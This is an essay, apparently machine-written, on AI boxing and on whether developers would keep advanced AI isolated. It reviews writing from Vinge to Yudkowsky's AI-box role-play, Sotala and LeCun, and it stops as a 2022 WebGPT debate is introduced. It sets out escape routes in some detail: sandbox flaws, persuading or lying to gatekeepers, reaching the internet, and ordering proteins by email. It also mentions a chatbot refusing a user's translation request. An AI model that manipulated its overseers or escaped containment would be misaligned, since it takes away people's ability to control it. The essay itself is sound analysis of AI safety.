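# The forecast that AI developers would not keep advanced AI isolated

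## What it means to keep an AI in a box

AI boxing is the practice of limiting what an artificial intelligence system can reach or affect. Some writers call this containment or confinement. A developer might run the system on a computer without a network connection, keep it away from other software, or let it communicate only through short typed answers. If the system has faults, or aims that its makers did not intend, the damage should stay inside the box, where the makers can study the system and repair or delete it.

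The idea of keeping an AI in a box comes from the debate over advanced AI, meaning systems that would match or surpass people at most intellectual work. Since the 1990s, some of those who fear such systems have forecast that developers would connect capable AI to the internet and let it use software tools and run code, instead of confining it. Judging that forecast requires a careful definition of isolation, because a developer can isolate a system in some respects but not others, or isolate it in the laboratory and then connect it at release.

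In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom classed boxing as a form of capability control, which limits what an AI can do, as distinct from methods that shape its goals. *Superintelligence 13* (2014), a reading-group guide to the book, summarises boxing as minimising interaction between the AI and the outside world. Stunting, another form of capability control, makes the system itself less able, whereas a boxed system may be as able as any other but has less access to the outside world. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) reported general agreement among specialists that capability control is a temporary measure at best.

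### Early proposals

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, suggested that developers first create human-level and more-than-human AI inside computer simulations, where they could watch how the systems behaved before giving them any access to the real world. He called the ideal a "leakproof singularity". A singularity is a runaway process in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. In a leakproof one, nothing inside the simulation could act on the outside world, and the developers would neither talk to the systems nor let them learn about human beings, since a sufficiently intelligent system could use that knowledge to get itself released. If the systems proved benign, the developers could gradually lower the barriers, beginning with limited communication. Chalmers thought perfect isolation was unattainable but an approximation was still worth having in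 the early stages.

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2011) treated isolating an AI as a formal confinement problem and proposed a protocol for a tighter box, which he thought might delay the harms. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the oracle, an AI confined to answering questions, and found considerable difficulties even with so narrow a system. They recommended physical confinement in every case but said it would not be enough.

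Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy made containment a research problem in its own right in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at a roughly human level across most tasks. They reasoned that a prudent team will test its system before using it, but that testing a system as intelligent as its testers may be dangerous, so the tests need a container. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), the same three researchers described containment as a way to test and develop systems that would eventually be safe enough to use without it.

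### The channels

Keeping an AI in a box means deciding which channels between it and the outside world stay closed. A program that can pass nothing to the outside world does little more than use electricity, so an AI system needs at least one open channel to accomplish anything else.

Live network access is the most obvious connection between an AI and the outside world. It lets a system fetch pages, send messages and contact any machine that accepts connections. Training on text copied from the internet gives a system knowledge of the world but no immediate way to act on it. Chalmers would have ruled out even this training, because a superintelligence with access to human texts could model its keepers' psychology. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn from vast quantities of human writing, so they failed his condition even before anyone gave them tools.

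Tools are other programs that the system can call on, such as a search engine, a calendar or a payment service. The system produces a request in a set format, and the surrounding software carries it out. Code execution is the most general tool, because a system that can write and run programs can make many tools that nobody supplied. Developers usually try to limit the consequences with a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to stop software inside it from affecting anything outside. Sandboxes are themselves software and have bugs. When Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws, they found that every major sandboxing product they looked at had shown critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years.

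Accounts and credentials let a system do more with the services it can reach over a network. For example, any program with a network connection can load a bank's login page, but it needs the password to move money. Storage that lasts between sessions lets a system pursue a plan over weeks or leave notes for its later runs. *The AGI Containment Problem* lists storage that lasts between tests among the channels that a container has to close.

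The remaining channel is the people who read the output. If an employee pastes a command suggested by the system into a company server, the system gains access to that server regardless of the network settings. An air gap, the physical separation of a computer from every outside network, is therefore not enough to box an AI. The strictest containment that Babcock and colleagues describe would also prevent the system from sending messages complex enough to manipulate the person reading them. They also say that an air gap does not protect the tests, the monitoring equipment or the hardware from the system.

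Several common names for kinds of AI describe which channels are open. An oracle affects the world only through the people who read its answers. A tool AI supplies information or plans, and people take the actions. A navigation program that gets live traffic data over a network can still be a tool AI, because the driver does the steering. An agent takes actions itself, over many steps, towards a goal that someone has given it. It needs tools, and often credentials and memory. Turning a modern language model from an oracle into an agent may require little change to the model and much more to the software around it, which makes the step easy for both the developer and its customers.

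### The stages at which a channel can open

Each channel can be open or shut at each of four stages in a system's life. During training, the developer adjusts the system by having it predict text or practise tasks, and practising programming or web research may require running code or loading pages. During testing, the developer or an outside evaluator measures what the system can do and how it behaves. During internal use, the company's staff put the system to work, perhaps on company software and with company passwords. The fourth stage, public release, is the one outsiders see.

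A company can open or close each of the six channels at each of the four stages, so it has twenty-four separate choices and can combine them in almost any way. It could test a model in a sandbox without a network, give its engineers a copy with wide access to internal systems, and sell the public a version with no outside access beyond web search. The company could then truthfully say either that it had boxed the model or that it had not.

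Release also takes away some of the developer's control over what the system is connected to. If a company offers a model that only produces text, a customer can write a short program that feeds the text into a command line, which lets the model run code. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone with suitable hardware can run it with whatever connections they like. Developers can therefore keep a promise to isolate a system much more easily before release than after.

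### Isolation and access limits

Developers can also reduce risk by limiting who may use a system or what it will do for its users. These access limits are easy to confuse with boxing.

An evaluator isolates a new model by running it on a machine with no network connection and wiping the machine afterwards. A company imposes access limits when it sells a model only to vetted security firms and trains it to refuse requests for working cyberweapons. Those firms may let the model browse the web, run programs and log in to their clients' servers, so a model with few users can still act on many outside systems.

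Access limits protect against misuse by the people they exclude. Boxing addresses a different danger, that the system itself will do something its operators did not intend. Access limits help with that mainly by limiting the number of places where it could happen. If a developer announces that a powerful model will go only to selected partners, the model may or may not be in a box.

### Three claims that people run together

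Critics of boxing have argued that it would fail, that it would be worthless, and that nobody would bother with it. These are separate claims, and evidence for one can be irrelevant to another or even weaken it.

One claim about the strength of boxes is that they would not hold an AI much more intelligent than its keepers. Chalmers held that a superintelligence that wanted to leave a virtual world almost certainly would, and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky staged role-plays in which a person playing the AI tried to talk a human gatekeeper into letting it out. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) went further and argued that containment is impossible in principle. Their proof starts from Alan Turing's result that no single procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose some procedure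 could always tell whether a program will harm humans. For any program, one could build a new program that runs the original and then, if the original stops, does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when the original stops, so the procedure could also tell whether the original stops. Turing's result rules this out, so no procedure can always tell whether a program will harm humans.

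The theorem is sound, but it is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as a control strategy that blocks a superintelligence whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. A developer who blocks everything doesn't need to predict harm. The proof itself relies on that kind of isolation, since it treats running the original program as harmless because the program cannot affect the external world. The theorem shows that no control strategy can judge every possible program correctly. It leaves open whether an isolated machine would stay isolated, which depends on engineering and human weakness.

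One objection to sealing an AI off completely is that a box tight enough to be safe would make the AI useless. Chalmers called a truly leakproof singularity "impossible, or at least pointless", because an AI must have some effect on people to be of any use. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that putting a superintelligence in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, would mean giving up its benefits. The strength of this objection depends on how much useful work an AI can do with only limited contact with the outside world.

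The forecast is that developers will not use the box. This doesn't depend on whether boxes work, since a company might skip one that worked perfectly and cost little, out of haste or because it saw no danger, and developers might go on building boxes even if every box leaked. The early proposals give the forecast little direct attention. Babcock and his colleagues wrote for careful research teams. Chalmers remarked that financial, intellectual or military competition might push builders to ignore constraints, then largely set the practical question aside. *Superintelligence 13* listed the likely pressure to develop uncontrolled AI among topics to investigate.

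The claims are connected, because if safe boxes are useless, developers have a motive to open them. Babcock and colleagues worried about a small-scale version of this, in which researchers could work with a container only up to a point, and then one of them would break something critical to security to get around a limitation.

### Three versions of the forecast

"Developers will connect capable AI" covers predictions of very different difficulty, and it helps to score them separately.

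The everyday-product version of the forecast covers released systems that few people thought could cause a catastrophe. It succeeds if the leading developers deliberately and routinely give their general products live web access, tools and code execution. It would have failed if sealed, text-only products had remained the norm for years after connected ones became practical. A chatbot that runs code in a sandbox without network access counts as a partial success, because it can execute code but cannot reach the web. This version is the easiest to get right, because a developer who believes a product is harmless has no reason to box it.

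The dangerous-model version matters more because it applies to systems that their own developers have declared dangerous in some respect, for instance because they could help to attack computer networks. The developer has therefore acknowledged the reason for a box. If the company still connects such a model to networks, tools or credentials, whether for the public, chosen customers or its own staff, that supports the forecast. Evidence against the forecast would be a company keeping the model on offline machines, with no credentials and few, closely watched outputs, until it has dealt with the danger. Access limits alone are not enough to settle the question, and neither is withholding a model from the public if employees are using it with every channel open.

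The test-environment version of the forecast is that developers would not keep AI reliably isolated even in training and testing, where the case for isolation is strongest and customers are not yet asking for anything. Evidence for it would include evaluations run with live internet access that the task did not need, and supposedly sealed environments that had a route to the outside because somebody set them up carelessly. A long record of training and testing in environments without such a route, preferably one that outsiders had checked, would be evidence against it. How much an escape supports the forecast depends on its cause. If a system gets out through a gap that ordinary care would have closed, the developer did not maintain the box. If it gets out of a well-kept box through a flaw that nobody knew about, the escape supports the claim that boxes leak but is much weaker evidence for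 the forecast.

The evidence for this version is also the most lopsided. Anyone can see what a released product connects to, but the public learns about a laboratory's test environments mostly from the laboratory's disclosures or when something goes wrong. Because uneventful sealed runs don't make news, a list of reported breaches can show that isolation sometimes failed but not how often it held.

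## What pessimists wrote before 2023

Before 2023, people who feared advanced AI wrote far more about whether isolating it would work than about whether developers would do so. Some did forecast that developers would not keep it isolated, mostly in lesser-known writings, but none gave a date or a probability.

### Vinge on confinement

In March 1993 the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay on superhuman machines, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his writing on nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine such machines, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical" (Vinge 1993).

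Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked at home with only limited data access to the outside world and to their masters, who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner. In a year of the prisoner's planning, the masters would do about half a minute's worth of thinking. Vinge had little doubt that over a period of years the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free.

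Vinge argued that confinement would fail even if the masters wanted to keep their prisoner, because acting on the prisoner's advice would set it free. They could refuse all advice, but then they would gain nothing from having a prisoner that thinks so fast. The argument also depends on the difference in speed, so it doesn't cover a machine that thinks at roughly the same pace as its masters.

Vinge came closer to the forecast when he discussed rules built into the machine's mind, which he treated as another kind of confinement. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so human competition would favour the more dangerous design. He was predicting what developers would choose, though his prediction was about the machine's rules of conduct and not its network connection.

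Vinge wrote in the essay that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", a period that ended in 2023. The prediction did not cover when anyone would connect an AI to anything. Vinge was also not clearly a pessimist, in the sense of someone who thinks catastrophe is likely by default. In his notes for a later lecture, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, he called the singularity "the most likely of the non-disasters".

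### The AI-box role-play

Yudkowsky began his role-plays in 2002 to test whether a person could keep refusing to release a boxed AI. His web page on the role-play begins with an imagined argument. One speaker proposes sealed hardware with a single communications channel to the programmers. The other answers that this might work for an AI less intelligent than people, but that a "transhuman" one, with abilities beyond any person's, would talk its way out: "Humans are not secure." The first speaker insists that he could say no, so the second proposes that they test this.

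The two players talk in a private text chat for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper has not released the AI by the end, the AI player pays a small sum. Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and against David McFadzean that July for $20. The only agreed rules in those two games were secrecy and the minimum time. He wrote the full protocol afterwards to guide future games, and said he had voluntarily followed the AI player's half of it in both of these.

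Under the protocol, the AI player may lie and ignore the usual ethics of persuasion, but may not offer the gatekeeper real money or make real-world threats. The AI player also decides what happens in the story. For example, a gatekeeper who demands a cure for cancer gets one and cannot then say that it killed the patients. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including bad logic or dropping out of character, as long as the conversation continues.

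The AI wins only if the gatekeeper releases it voluntarily. It does not win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release, persuading them to accept the blueprint of a dangerous device, or getting "input-only" internet access, which lets it send GET requests, the messages a browser uses to fetch a page. Yudkowsky excluded these cases even though he thought a real AI could obviously use them to escape, because he wanted to test only the very strong claim that an AI could take over a human mind through a text terminal.

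The results of the games are mixed. *AI-Box Experiment*, an online account of them, records that Yudkowsky won both 2002 games. He then played three more for stakes of up to $5,000, won one, lost two, and stopped in 2005. According to *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, another player, Justin Corwin, ran 26 games, and both men won on many occasions but not all. Yudkowsky's opponents had approached him, whereas Corwin approached his own and set no time limit. A later player using the name Tuxedage lost a game in January 2013, reported two wins that September, and lost two more games before the end of that month.

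Yudkowsky has never published the text of his five games. His protocol forbids either player to reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. He reasoned that people who read a transcript would say it would not have convinced them, while people who don't know what happened cannot talk themselves into believing they would have resisted. The AI Alignment Forum lists a published log of a game between two of its users. But for Yudkowsky's games, which made the role-play famous, outsiders cannot tell whether the gatekeepers gave in to an argument that a real keeper might hear or to something peculiar to a game between two people interested in AI.

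Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but they can support a narrow conclusion. He would play only against people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine how even a transhuman AI might persuade them. Those who then let him out were wrong to be so confident. A far more capable persuader might do better than Yudkowsky did, so the games that the gatekeepers won offer little reassurance. The results cannot establish how often trained staff would give in, particularly staff with colleagues to consult, because the players were few and self-selected.

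Yudkowsky's AI-box role-play has almost no bearing on the forecast, because it assumes that somebody has already isolated the AI and that the gatekeeper intends to keep it isolated. The gatekeeper also decides alone, with no committee or employer. The protocol forbids real payments, so it leaves out the commercial reward that might lead a company to release an AI without any persuasion from it. Even if the gatekeeper had won all five games, developers might still have connected their systems to the internet on the first day.

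### Oracles "likely to be released"

Kaj Sotala, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded, came much closer to the forecast in a survey he wrote with Yampolskiy, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015). It reviewed proposals for keeping AGI from causing disaster, including oracles. Sotala and Yampolskiy predicted that "oracles are likely to be released", since many factors would tempt an owner to turn an oracle into an agent. They wrote that the agent would be far more effective but also far more dangerous.

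Sotala and Yampolskiy took their main example from finance. Trading programs already made decisions in fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each one. Traders with longer horizons also gain from acting before their competitors, and a program that can draw on more kinds of knowledge can trade better. They therefore expected traders to adopt most advances towards AGI quickly, with little chance for anyone to vet the decisions. They concluded that oracles were unlikely to stay pure oracles for long.

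They found a similar tendency in the armed forces. The US military wanted to move its operators from "in the loop", where a person must order each potentially lethal action, to "on the loop", where a person supervises and can step in. Some missile-defence systems already gave the operator only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. They concluded from such cases that autonomous systems would increasingly dominate any broad field with high stakes, active opponents and a need for speed. Users whose opponents relied on such systems might have little choice but to hand over more control too. Citing earlier work by Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, they also argued that speculative long-term risks were unlikely to lead governments to regulate AGI, because it is not clearly defined and has obvious economic benefits.

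This is a clear statement that owners would let the AI out because of their incentives, without the AI having to escape. It is hard to score precisely, because "likely" could mean many probabilities and "for long" sets no deadline. The survey says that many people expected AGI within twenty to one hundred years, but that range is for when the technology would arrive, not when owners would release it. The examples in the oracle discussion are trading programs and weapons, whose users need speed, so the argument applies less directly to a general assistant that answers questions from the public.

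Sotala and Yampolskiy still listed AGI confinement and oracles among the most promising proposals for the medium term. A safeguard can be worth developing even if most owners will be tempted to remove it, because some may resist and others may delay.

### Sotala on voluntary release

Sotala returned to the subject in blog posts in 2016 and 2018. Critics had objected that in the usual story of AI catastrophe, a long chain of events must all happen. Sotala replied in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that many of these events have alternatives, so preventing one leaves others possible. Escape was only one way for an AI to become able to act on its own. Its makers might release it, or it might stay confined while people did whatever it advised.

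The 2016 post gives four reasons for release, beginning with money and competition. Businesses have long automated whatever they can, and Sotala expected those that put AI in charge of more work to outcompete the rest. He thought the pressure would probably begin while AI was still "comfortably narrow" and grow as systems became more general. He allowed that the risk of an expensive malfunction might restrain large, established companies, but he expected start-ups to take that risk to overtake them. Financial firms went on trusting programs with enormous sums even after a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 2012.

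Some developers might release an AI for ethical or philosophical reasons. A designer could come to see the system as something like a child that deserved to act freely, even while knowing it could not suffer.

A third motive is confidence. Researchers may believe that a system is too weak to do harm, or that they have given it human values. Sotala observed that AI research in 2016 involved no confinement safeguards and that many systems were connected directly to the internet. He considered this reasonable because nobody's system was anywhere near general intelligence. He hoped that researchers would introduce safeguards as their systems became more general, and thought that this would depend on the safety culture of the field and of each research group.

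His last reason was desperation. Someone dying or on the losing side of a war might free a dangerous AI because even a small chance of rescue seems better than near-certain death.

In a 2018 summary of a book chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala added criminal or terrorist purposes to the list. He also described a "gradual takeover", in which companies, governments and individuals hand one function after another to narrow systems, and upgrades eventually make some of them generally intelligent. By then people know the arrangement is risky, but it makes money and they depend on it too heavily to give it up easily. In another scenario, an adviser AI at Google stays formally confined while the company follows its recommendations into increasingly questionable decisions.

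These posts state the forecast more fully than anything the better-known pessimists had written, but their argument needs only one reckless developer, while the forecast is about what developers in general do. Sotala pointed out that a careful group's success in containing its AI may be of limited benefit if another group later sets one free. If one start-up connected its AI while every large laboratory kept its own isolated, the forecast would be wrong even though Sotala's warning had come true.

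The release he described also goes well beyond web access, because an AI that runs a company makes decisions with the company's money, while a chatbot with a search tool fetches pages for its user. His hope for better safeguards left open what developers would do with a system they themselves thought dangerous, so he supports the everyday-product version of the forecast more firmly than the dangerous-model version. He gave no date or probability for any of the routes.

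### Two statements from 2021 and 2022

In December 2021 OpenAI described WebGPT, a language model that could search the web and follow links, and users of LessWrong discussed whether the company had let an AI out of the box. One participant replied that OpenAI had no AGI to let out, and wondered what anyone had expected it to do with its smaller models. To follow links, the model could send only GET requests. By convention these change nothing on the site that receives them, but on many sites they have logged users out or deleted files. In his 2002 protocol, Yudkowsky had treated the same kind of access as an obvious way for a real AI to get loose.

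A commenter then said the core lesson was that anyone who talks about boxing should admit that the kind of organisation that would develop AGI does not do it. The next remark in the discussion was that boxing had therefore always been irrelevant.

The comment states the forecast more flatly than any earlier text. It covers every organisation able to build AGI and has none of Sotala's conditions. It was partly a description, though, because it responded to something a company had already done. As a prediction, it assumes that developers would treat AGI the way OpenAI treated a model that hardly anybody considered dangerous. The objection that OpenAI had no AGI to let out applies directly to that assumption, because a laboratory might leave a weak system open and still isolate a strong one.

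Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (June 2022) is a numbered list of reasons why he expected AGI to kill everyone. It became one of the most widely read statements of the pessimist view. He argued that a sufficiently capable system with even a medium-bandwidth channel of influence on the world would have little difficulty gaining overwhelming power. His example was an AI that gets onto the internet and emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order. In a later item, he argued that boxing can work only on relatively weak AGIs, because the human operators are not secure systems.

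Twenty years after the role-play, Yudkowsky was still arguing that confining an AI would fail if it were capable enough, though he did not specify how capable it would have to be. In his illustration the AI reaches the internet, but his argument does not depend on whether its makers connected it or it got there on its own.

### The well-known texts and the obscure ones

The best-known pessimist writings mostly argue that boxes fail, while the clear statements that developers would not use them come from lesser-known writings. LessWrong's reference page on boxing, in a version last edited in September 2020, shows which questions the main debate had settled on. It covers whether people can stop the AI from interacting with the world and from persuading them to let it out, without discussing whether anyone would try to box it.

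Some well-known texts also discussed developers' choices, though with less emphasis than the obscure ones. Vinge expected competition to favour machines without strict rules, and Chalmers made a similar passing remark about builders who ignore constraints. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* includes a scenario in which years of good experience with increasingly capable AI persuade people that smarter systems are safer, until they are willing to release one that has behaved well in its sandbox. Yudkowsky touched on developers' choices in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that tool AI should be the default picture of AGI. According to *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, Yudkowsky answered that tool AI was not obviously the way AGI should or would be developed, and the essayist Gwern Branwen argued more directly that tool AIs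 would lose out to agents.

The emphasis made sense for people thinking about superintelligence, because if no box could hold such a system, it mattered less whether developers would use one. But it may also have done practical harm. After WebGPT, one LessWrong participant recalled that the community had mostly stopped discussing boxing once Yudkowsky had played his games, and that as a result nobody was pressing the laboratories to contain their systems. Another disputed this, saying that people broadly agreed boxing could not hold an ever more capable AI for long, but had reached no consensus against trying it to gain some months or years.

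A forum user later complained that, as far as they knew, nobody had highlighted the course AI development seemed to be taking, in which companies would connect gradually improving tools to the internet for profit. Safety tests might follow, the user wrote, but it would be hard to make an alarming result trigger a switch to air-gapped models. Sotala replied that something like this had always been one of his default scenarios, and he quoted the 2015 survey at length. He conceded that he had missed details such as the habit of releasing models by default, which depends on a kind of general-purpose pre-trained model he had not had in mind.

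Sotala also remembered once asking why anybody bothered with arguments about escape when financial incentives made release inevitable, but he could not find the comment. The published texts support his main point, because they are dated and anyone can read them. The remembered comment should count for very little, because "inevitable" is a much stronger word than any he used in the survey or the blog posts, and people easily recall their old predictions as bolder than they were. The forum user accepted the correction and joked that Sotala had hidden the idea in chapter 22 of a book, which the user had bought and partly read without noticing the chapter.

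The table lists the main texts by date. None relies mainly on the claim that a sealed AI would be worthless, though Sotala and Yampolskiy make the related point that agents are more effective than oracles.

| Text | Main claim | Date, probability or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Boxes fail | Thirty years for superhuman intelligence, no date for connection; assumes an AI that thinks far faster than its keepers |
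| Yudkowsky, AI-box page, 2002 | Boxes fail, because the AI can persuade its keeper | No date or probability; assumes an AI beyond human ability |
| Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015 | Owners will turn oracles into agents | "Likely", with no date; strongest where speed and competition matter |
| Sotala, 2016 | Some developers will release their AI, for any of four reasons | No date or probability; pressure grows as AI becomes more general |
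| Sotala, 2018 | The same, with a fifth reason | No date or probability |
| LessWrong comment, December 2021 | Organisations able to build AGI do not box | No date, probability or condition |
| Yudkowsky, *AGI Ruin*, 2022 | Boxes fail | No date or probability for connection; assumes a sufficiently capable AI |

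## What sceptics and moderates expected

The forecast deserves less credit if everyone shared it at the time. Since 2023, several well-known pessimists have said that it was contested, and that their opponents used to insist nobody would connect an advanced AI to the internet. The written record supports them only in part. Many people thought that developers could or should isolate advanced AI, but named, dated predictions that they would are much harder to find. Some moderates who considered the question closely expected developers to connect advanced AI to the internet and defended doing so.

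### The claims of vindication

In February 2023 Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Yudkowsky responded with a short imagined dialogue, reproduced in the LessWrong essay *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm*. One speaker, "Past EAs", represents effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, many of whom worry about AI. They tell him not to be ridiculous, because once AIs show signs of agency or self-awareness, or might see humans as threats, "their sensible makers won't connect them to the Internet". "Reality" answers, "lol this would make a great search engine".

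Yudkowsky does not name any of these past EAs or say when they spoke, and the prediction he gives them covers only systems that show certain warning signs. Whether Bing's chatbot showed such signs was disputed. A user had asked it to translate a tweet, and the essay's author was alarmed that it looked the tweet up unasked, recognised that the tweet was about itself and refused because it found the text offensive. A commenter replied that the search was probably a routine part of the product, and that the model was simulating a character and had no goals of its own. If the commenter was right, Microsoft had not connected the kind of system the imagined EAs were talking about.

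One commenter, a self-described layman, wrote that he had been sure Microsoft would take the chatbot down within 24 hours of a hostile exchange with a user, and that its decision to keep the chatbot running made no sense to him. He reported this expectation after the event, and it concerned withdrawing the chatbot rather than isolating it. Another commenter called the internet connection "obviously stupid" but said that it should not have changed anyone's opinion of Microsoft or OpenAI very much by that point. Microsoft responded to the chatbot's behaviour by ending conversations after a fixed number of messages, which limited access but left the chatbot connected to the search engine.

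Two months later the physicist Max Tegmark made a related complaint in TIME magazine. He wrote in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023) that the industry had broken four rules from the "conventional past wisdom" on avoiding an intelligence explosion, the runaway process behind a singularity. The rules were not to teach powerful AI to code, connect it to the internet, give it a public API (an interface that lets outside programmers build it into their own software) or start an arms race.

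Tegmark doesn't attribute the list to anyone, but people had certainly given advice of this kind. In discussing the rule about the internet, he says the AI should learn only the minimum it needs to help people, and not how to manipulate them. Chalmers's leakproof singularity was even stricter. But someone can recommend a rule while expecting developers to break it. Tegmark's list therefore shows that the industry departed from some earlier advice, without identifying anyone who had expected the industry to follow it.

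The third claim comes from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page in the book's online supplement, *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, says that "fifteen years ago" sceptics objected that "nobody would be dumb enough to give an AI much freedom of action". It says they expected anyone building an advanced AI to keep it in a physical and digital box, where it could affect the world only through highly trained and suitably paranoid gatekeepers. The page later calls these sceptics "the Pollyannas". It gives no names and no quotations from the time.

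This is the most specific of the three claims, because it describes a prediction about developers and dates it to around 2010. Yudkowsky and Soares say they replied with the usual objection that a fully sealed AI would be useless, and added that any channel wide enough to deliver a new technology would also be wide enough to do harm. In their example, the AI may speak only to one person, Alice, who builds what it designs without fully understanding it and so becomes the AI's arms and legs. This reply addresses whether a useful box can be safe, and does not forecast whether developers would use one. The page's flat statement that developers "won't" keep AI in a box is its answer for 2025, when developers' practices were publicly visible.

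Memory is an unreliable guide to arguments this old, even for the people who took part. According to a footnote on the same page, Yudkowsky staked nothing in the AI-box role-play, while the gatekeeper staked $20 and paid it after letting him out. His 2002 web page gives the opposite stakes, with only the AI player able to lose money. The discrepancy hardly matters to the role-play, but it suggests caution about an undated objection from unnamed people that somebody wrote down fifteen years later.

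Some real people, including Drexler and the gatekeepers in Yudkowsky's first two games, held views close to those of the remembered sceptics. But defending boxing as a plan only means saying that it could work if somebody tried it. Chalmers, for example, recommended isolation without counting on builders to practise it. Sceptics like those Yudkowsky and Soares describe may well have existed, in conversations and on mailing lists that nobody quotes. Without their words, nobody can check how confident they were or what sort of AI they had in mind.

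### LeCun, Pinker and Tyson

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and one of the most prominent sceptics, came closer than any other public figure to predicting isolation. At a press event in Paris in June 2023, he dismissed the idea that people might accidentally create a superintelligence that escapes their control before they notice (Kahn, 2023, *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*). He said people are "not stupid enough to roll out infinite power" to systems they have not thoroughly tested in "sandboxes and virtual environments".

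LeCun's dated prediction is about what developers will do when they test extremely powerful systems. It therefore bears on the test-environment version of the forecast and, less directly, on the dangerous-model version. It has little bearing on ordinary products, because a company could test a chatbot in a sandbox for months and then connect it to everything without proving him wrong. He did not mention internet access. Sandboxes often have none, but some test environments allow limited connections, so it is unclear whether he expected these systems to be tested offline.

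The date of his remark also limits what it can be evidence of. By June 2023 Bing's chatbot had been available for four months, and it was clear that companies would connect language models to search engines. Researchers at LeCun's own company had described a dialogue system that queried a search engine about six months before OpenAI published WebGPT. He can hardly have meant that developers would keep systems like these offline. He thought large language models were a passing technology, and Kahn quotes him as agreeing that they are not safe but adding that they are "also not the future". He could therefore accept that companies were connecting them to search engines without changing his view of the superintelligent systems he was discussing.

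LeCun also argued at the same event that an AI would still run in a data centre with "an off switch", and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it" (Fortune, 2023). The off switch works only if the operator controls every copy. Meta had tried to restrict its LLaMA language model to selected researchers earlier that year, but the full model, including its weights, soon leaked online. After such a leak, shutting down one data centre would not stop the copies running elsewhere. LeCun would presumably reply that LLaMA was not dangerous enough to need an off switch, which leaves the question of whether developers would recognise a dangerous system in time.

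LeCun's favourite comparison was with aircraft. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he argues against "the Eliezer Yudkowskys of the world", who he says think that a superintelligent system will immediately escape people's control if they get it slightly wrong and just turn it on. He compares this to building the first transatlantic jet, putting a thousand people in it without any tests, and hoping that it does not blow up. Nobody would be so stupid, he says, and airliners became extremely safe through decades of careful engineering. The comparison is a reasonable guide to industries in which failures are visible and the builder bears the consequences. It is a weaker guide to a product that seems to work well on its first day and whose worst failures, if the pessimists are right, would come only after it had become much more capable.

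Two other public sceptics have given similar replies. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that designers test a system before they hand control over to it, and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson has argued that people could unplug a machine that misbehaved. Neither reply is a prediction that developers would deny an AI network access. A company could test a system, as Pinker describes, and then connect it. Tyson's reply assumes only that somebody can still cut the power, which would be true of most connected software. All three men were explaining why catastrophe was unlikely, and they may have seen no need to ask what AI systems would be connected to.

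### Karnofsky's tools

Holden Karnofsky's views are a better test of early expectations because he wrote in 2012, long before any laboratory had a system worth isolating. He took the risk from AI seriously enough to argue about it at length with Yudkowsky's institute. He proposed tool AI as the default picture of AGI, which implied that people, rather than the AI, would continue to take actions.

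Karnofsky's picture of tool AI conflicts with the forecast that developers would let AI systems run code, send messages and spend money on their own. It is compatible with the forecast of internet access, which a tool AI can have. WebGPT, which looked things up to answer questions, was close to what he described. If he expected tools to stay the norm, the later spread of agents is evidence that he was wrong, but the spread of chatbots that search the web is not.

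LessWrong users who discussed the distinction between tools and agents saw how easily a tool could become an agent. One observed that if a program can separate making a plan from acting on it, a programmer can turn a tool into an agent by replacing the instruction to display the plan with an instruction to execute it. The same person was inclined to think that almost all powerful AIs in the near future would be tool-style systems, though with less confidence the more specific the definition became. An opponent objected that even reporting an answer is an action. Asked for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, a badly designed tool might announce a death so terrible that the patient kills himself, which removes the disease at no cost. The first person replied that a tool would choose its answer separately from how to present it. By then the discussion had moved from what developers would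 build to whether tools are safe, much as the wider debate did.

### The WebGPT debate of August 2022

The fullest evidence of what moderates expected comes from an argument on LessWrong in August 2022, six months before Microsoft launched its chatbot. The argument was about WebGPT, OpenAI's web-searching model from December 2021. The paper *WebGPT*, by Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, describes it as a version of the language model GPT-3.

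The four main participants worked on reducing the risk from advanced AI. Oliver Habryka ran LessWrong. Jacob Hilton had led the WebGPT project. Paul Christiano had led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He had since left to found his own research centre. Rohin Shah worked on alignment at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

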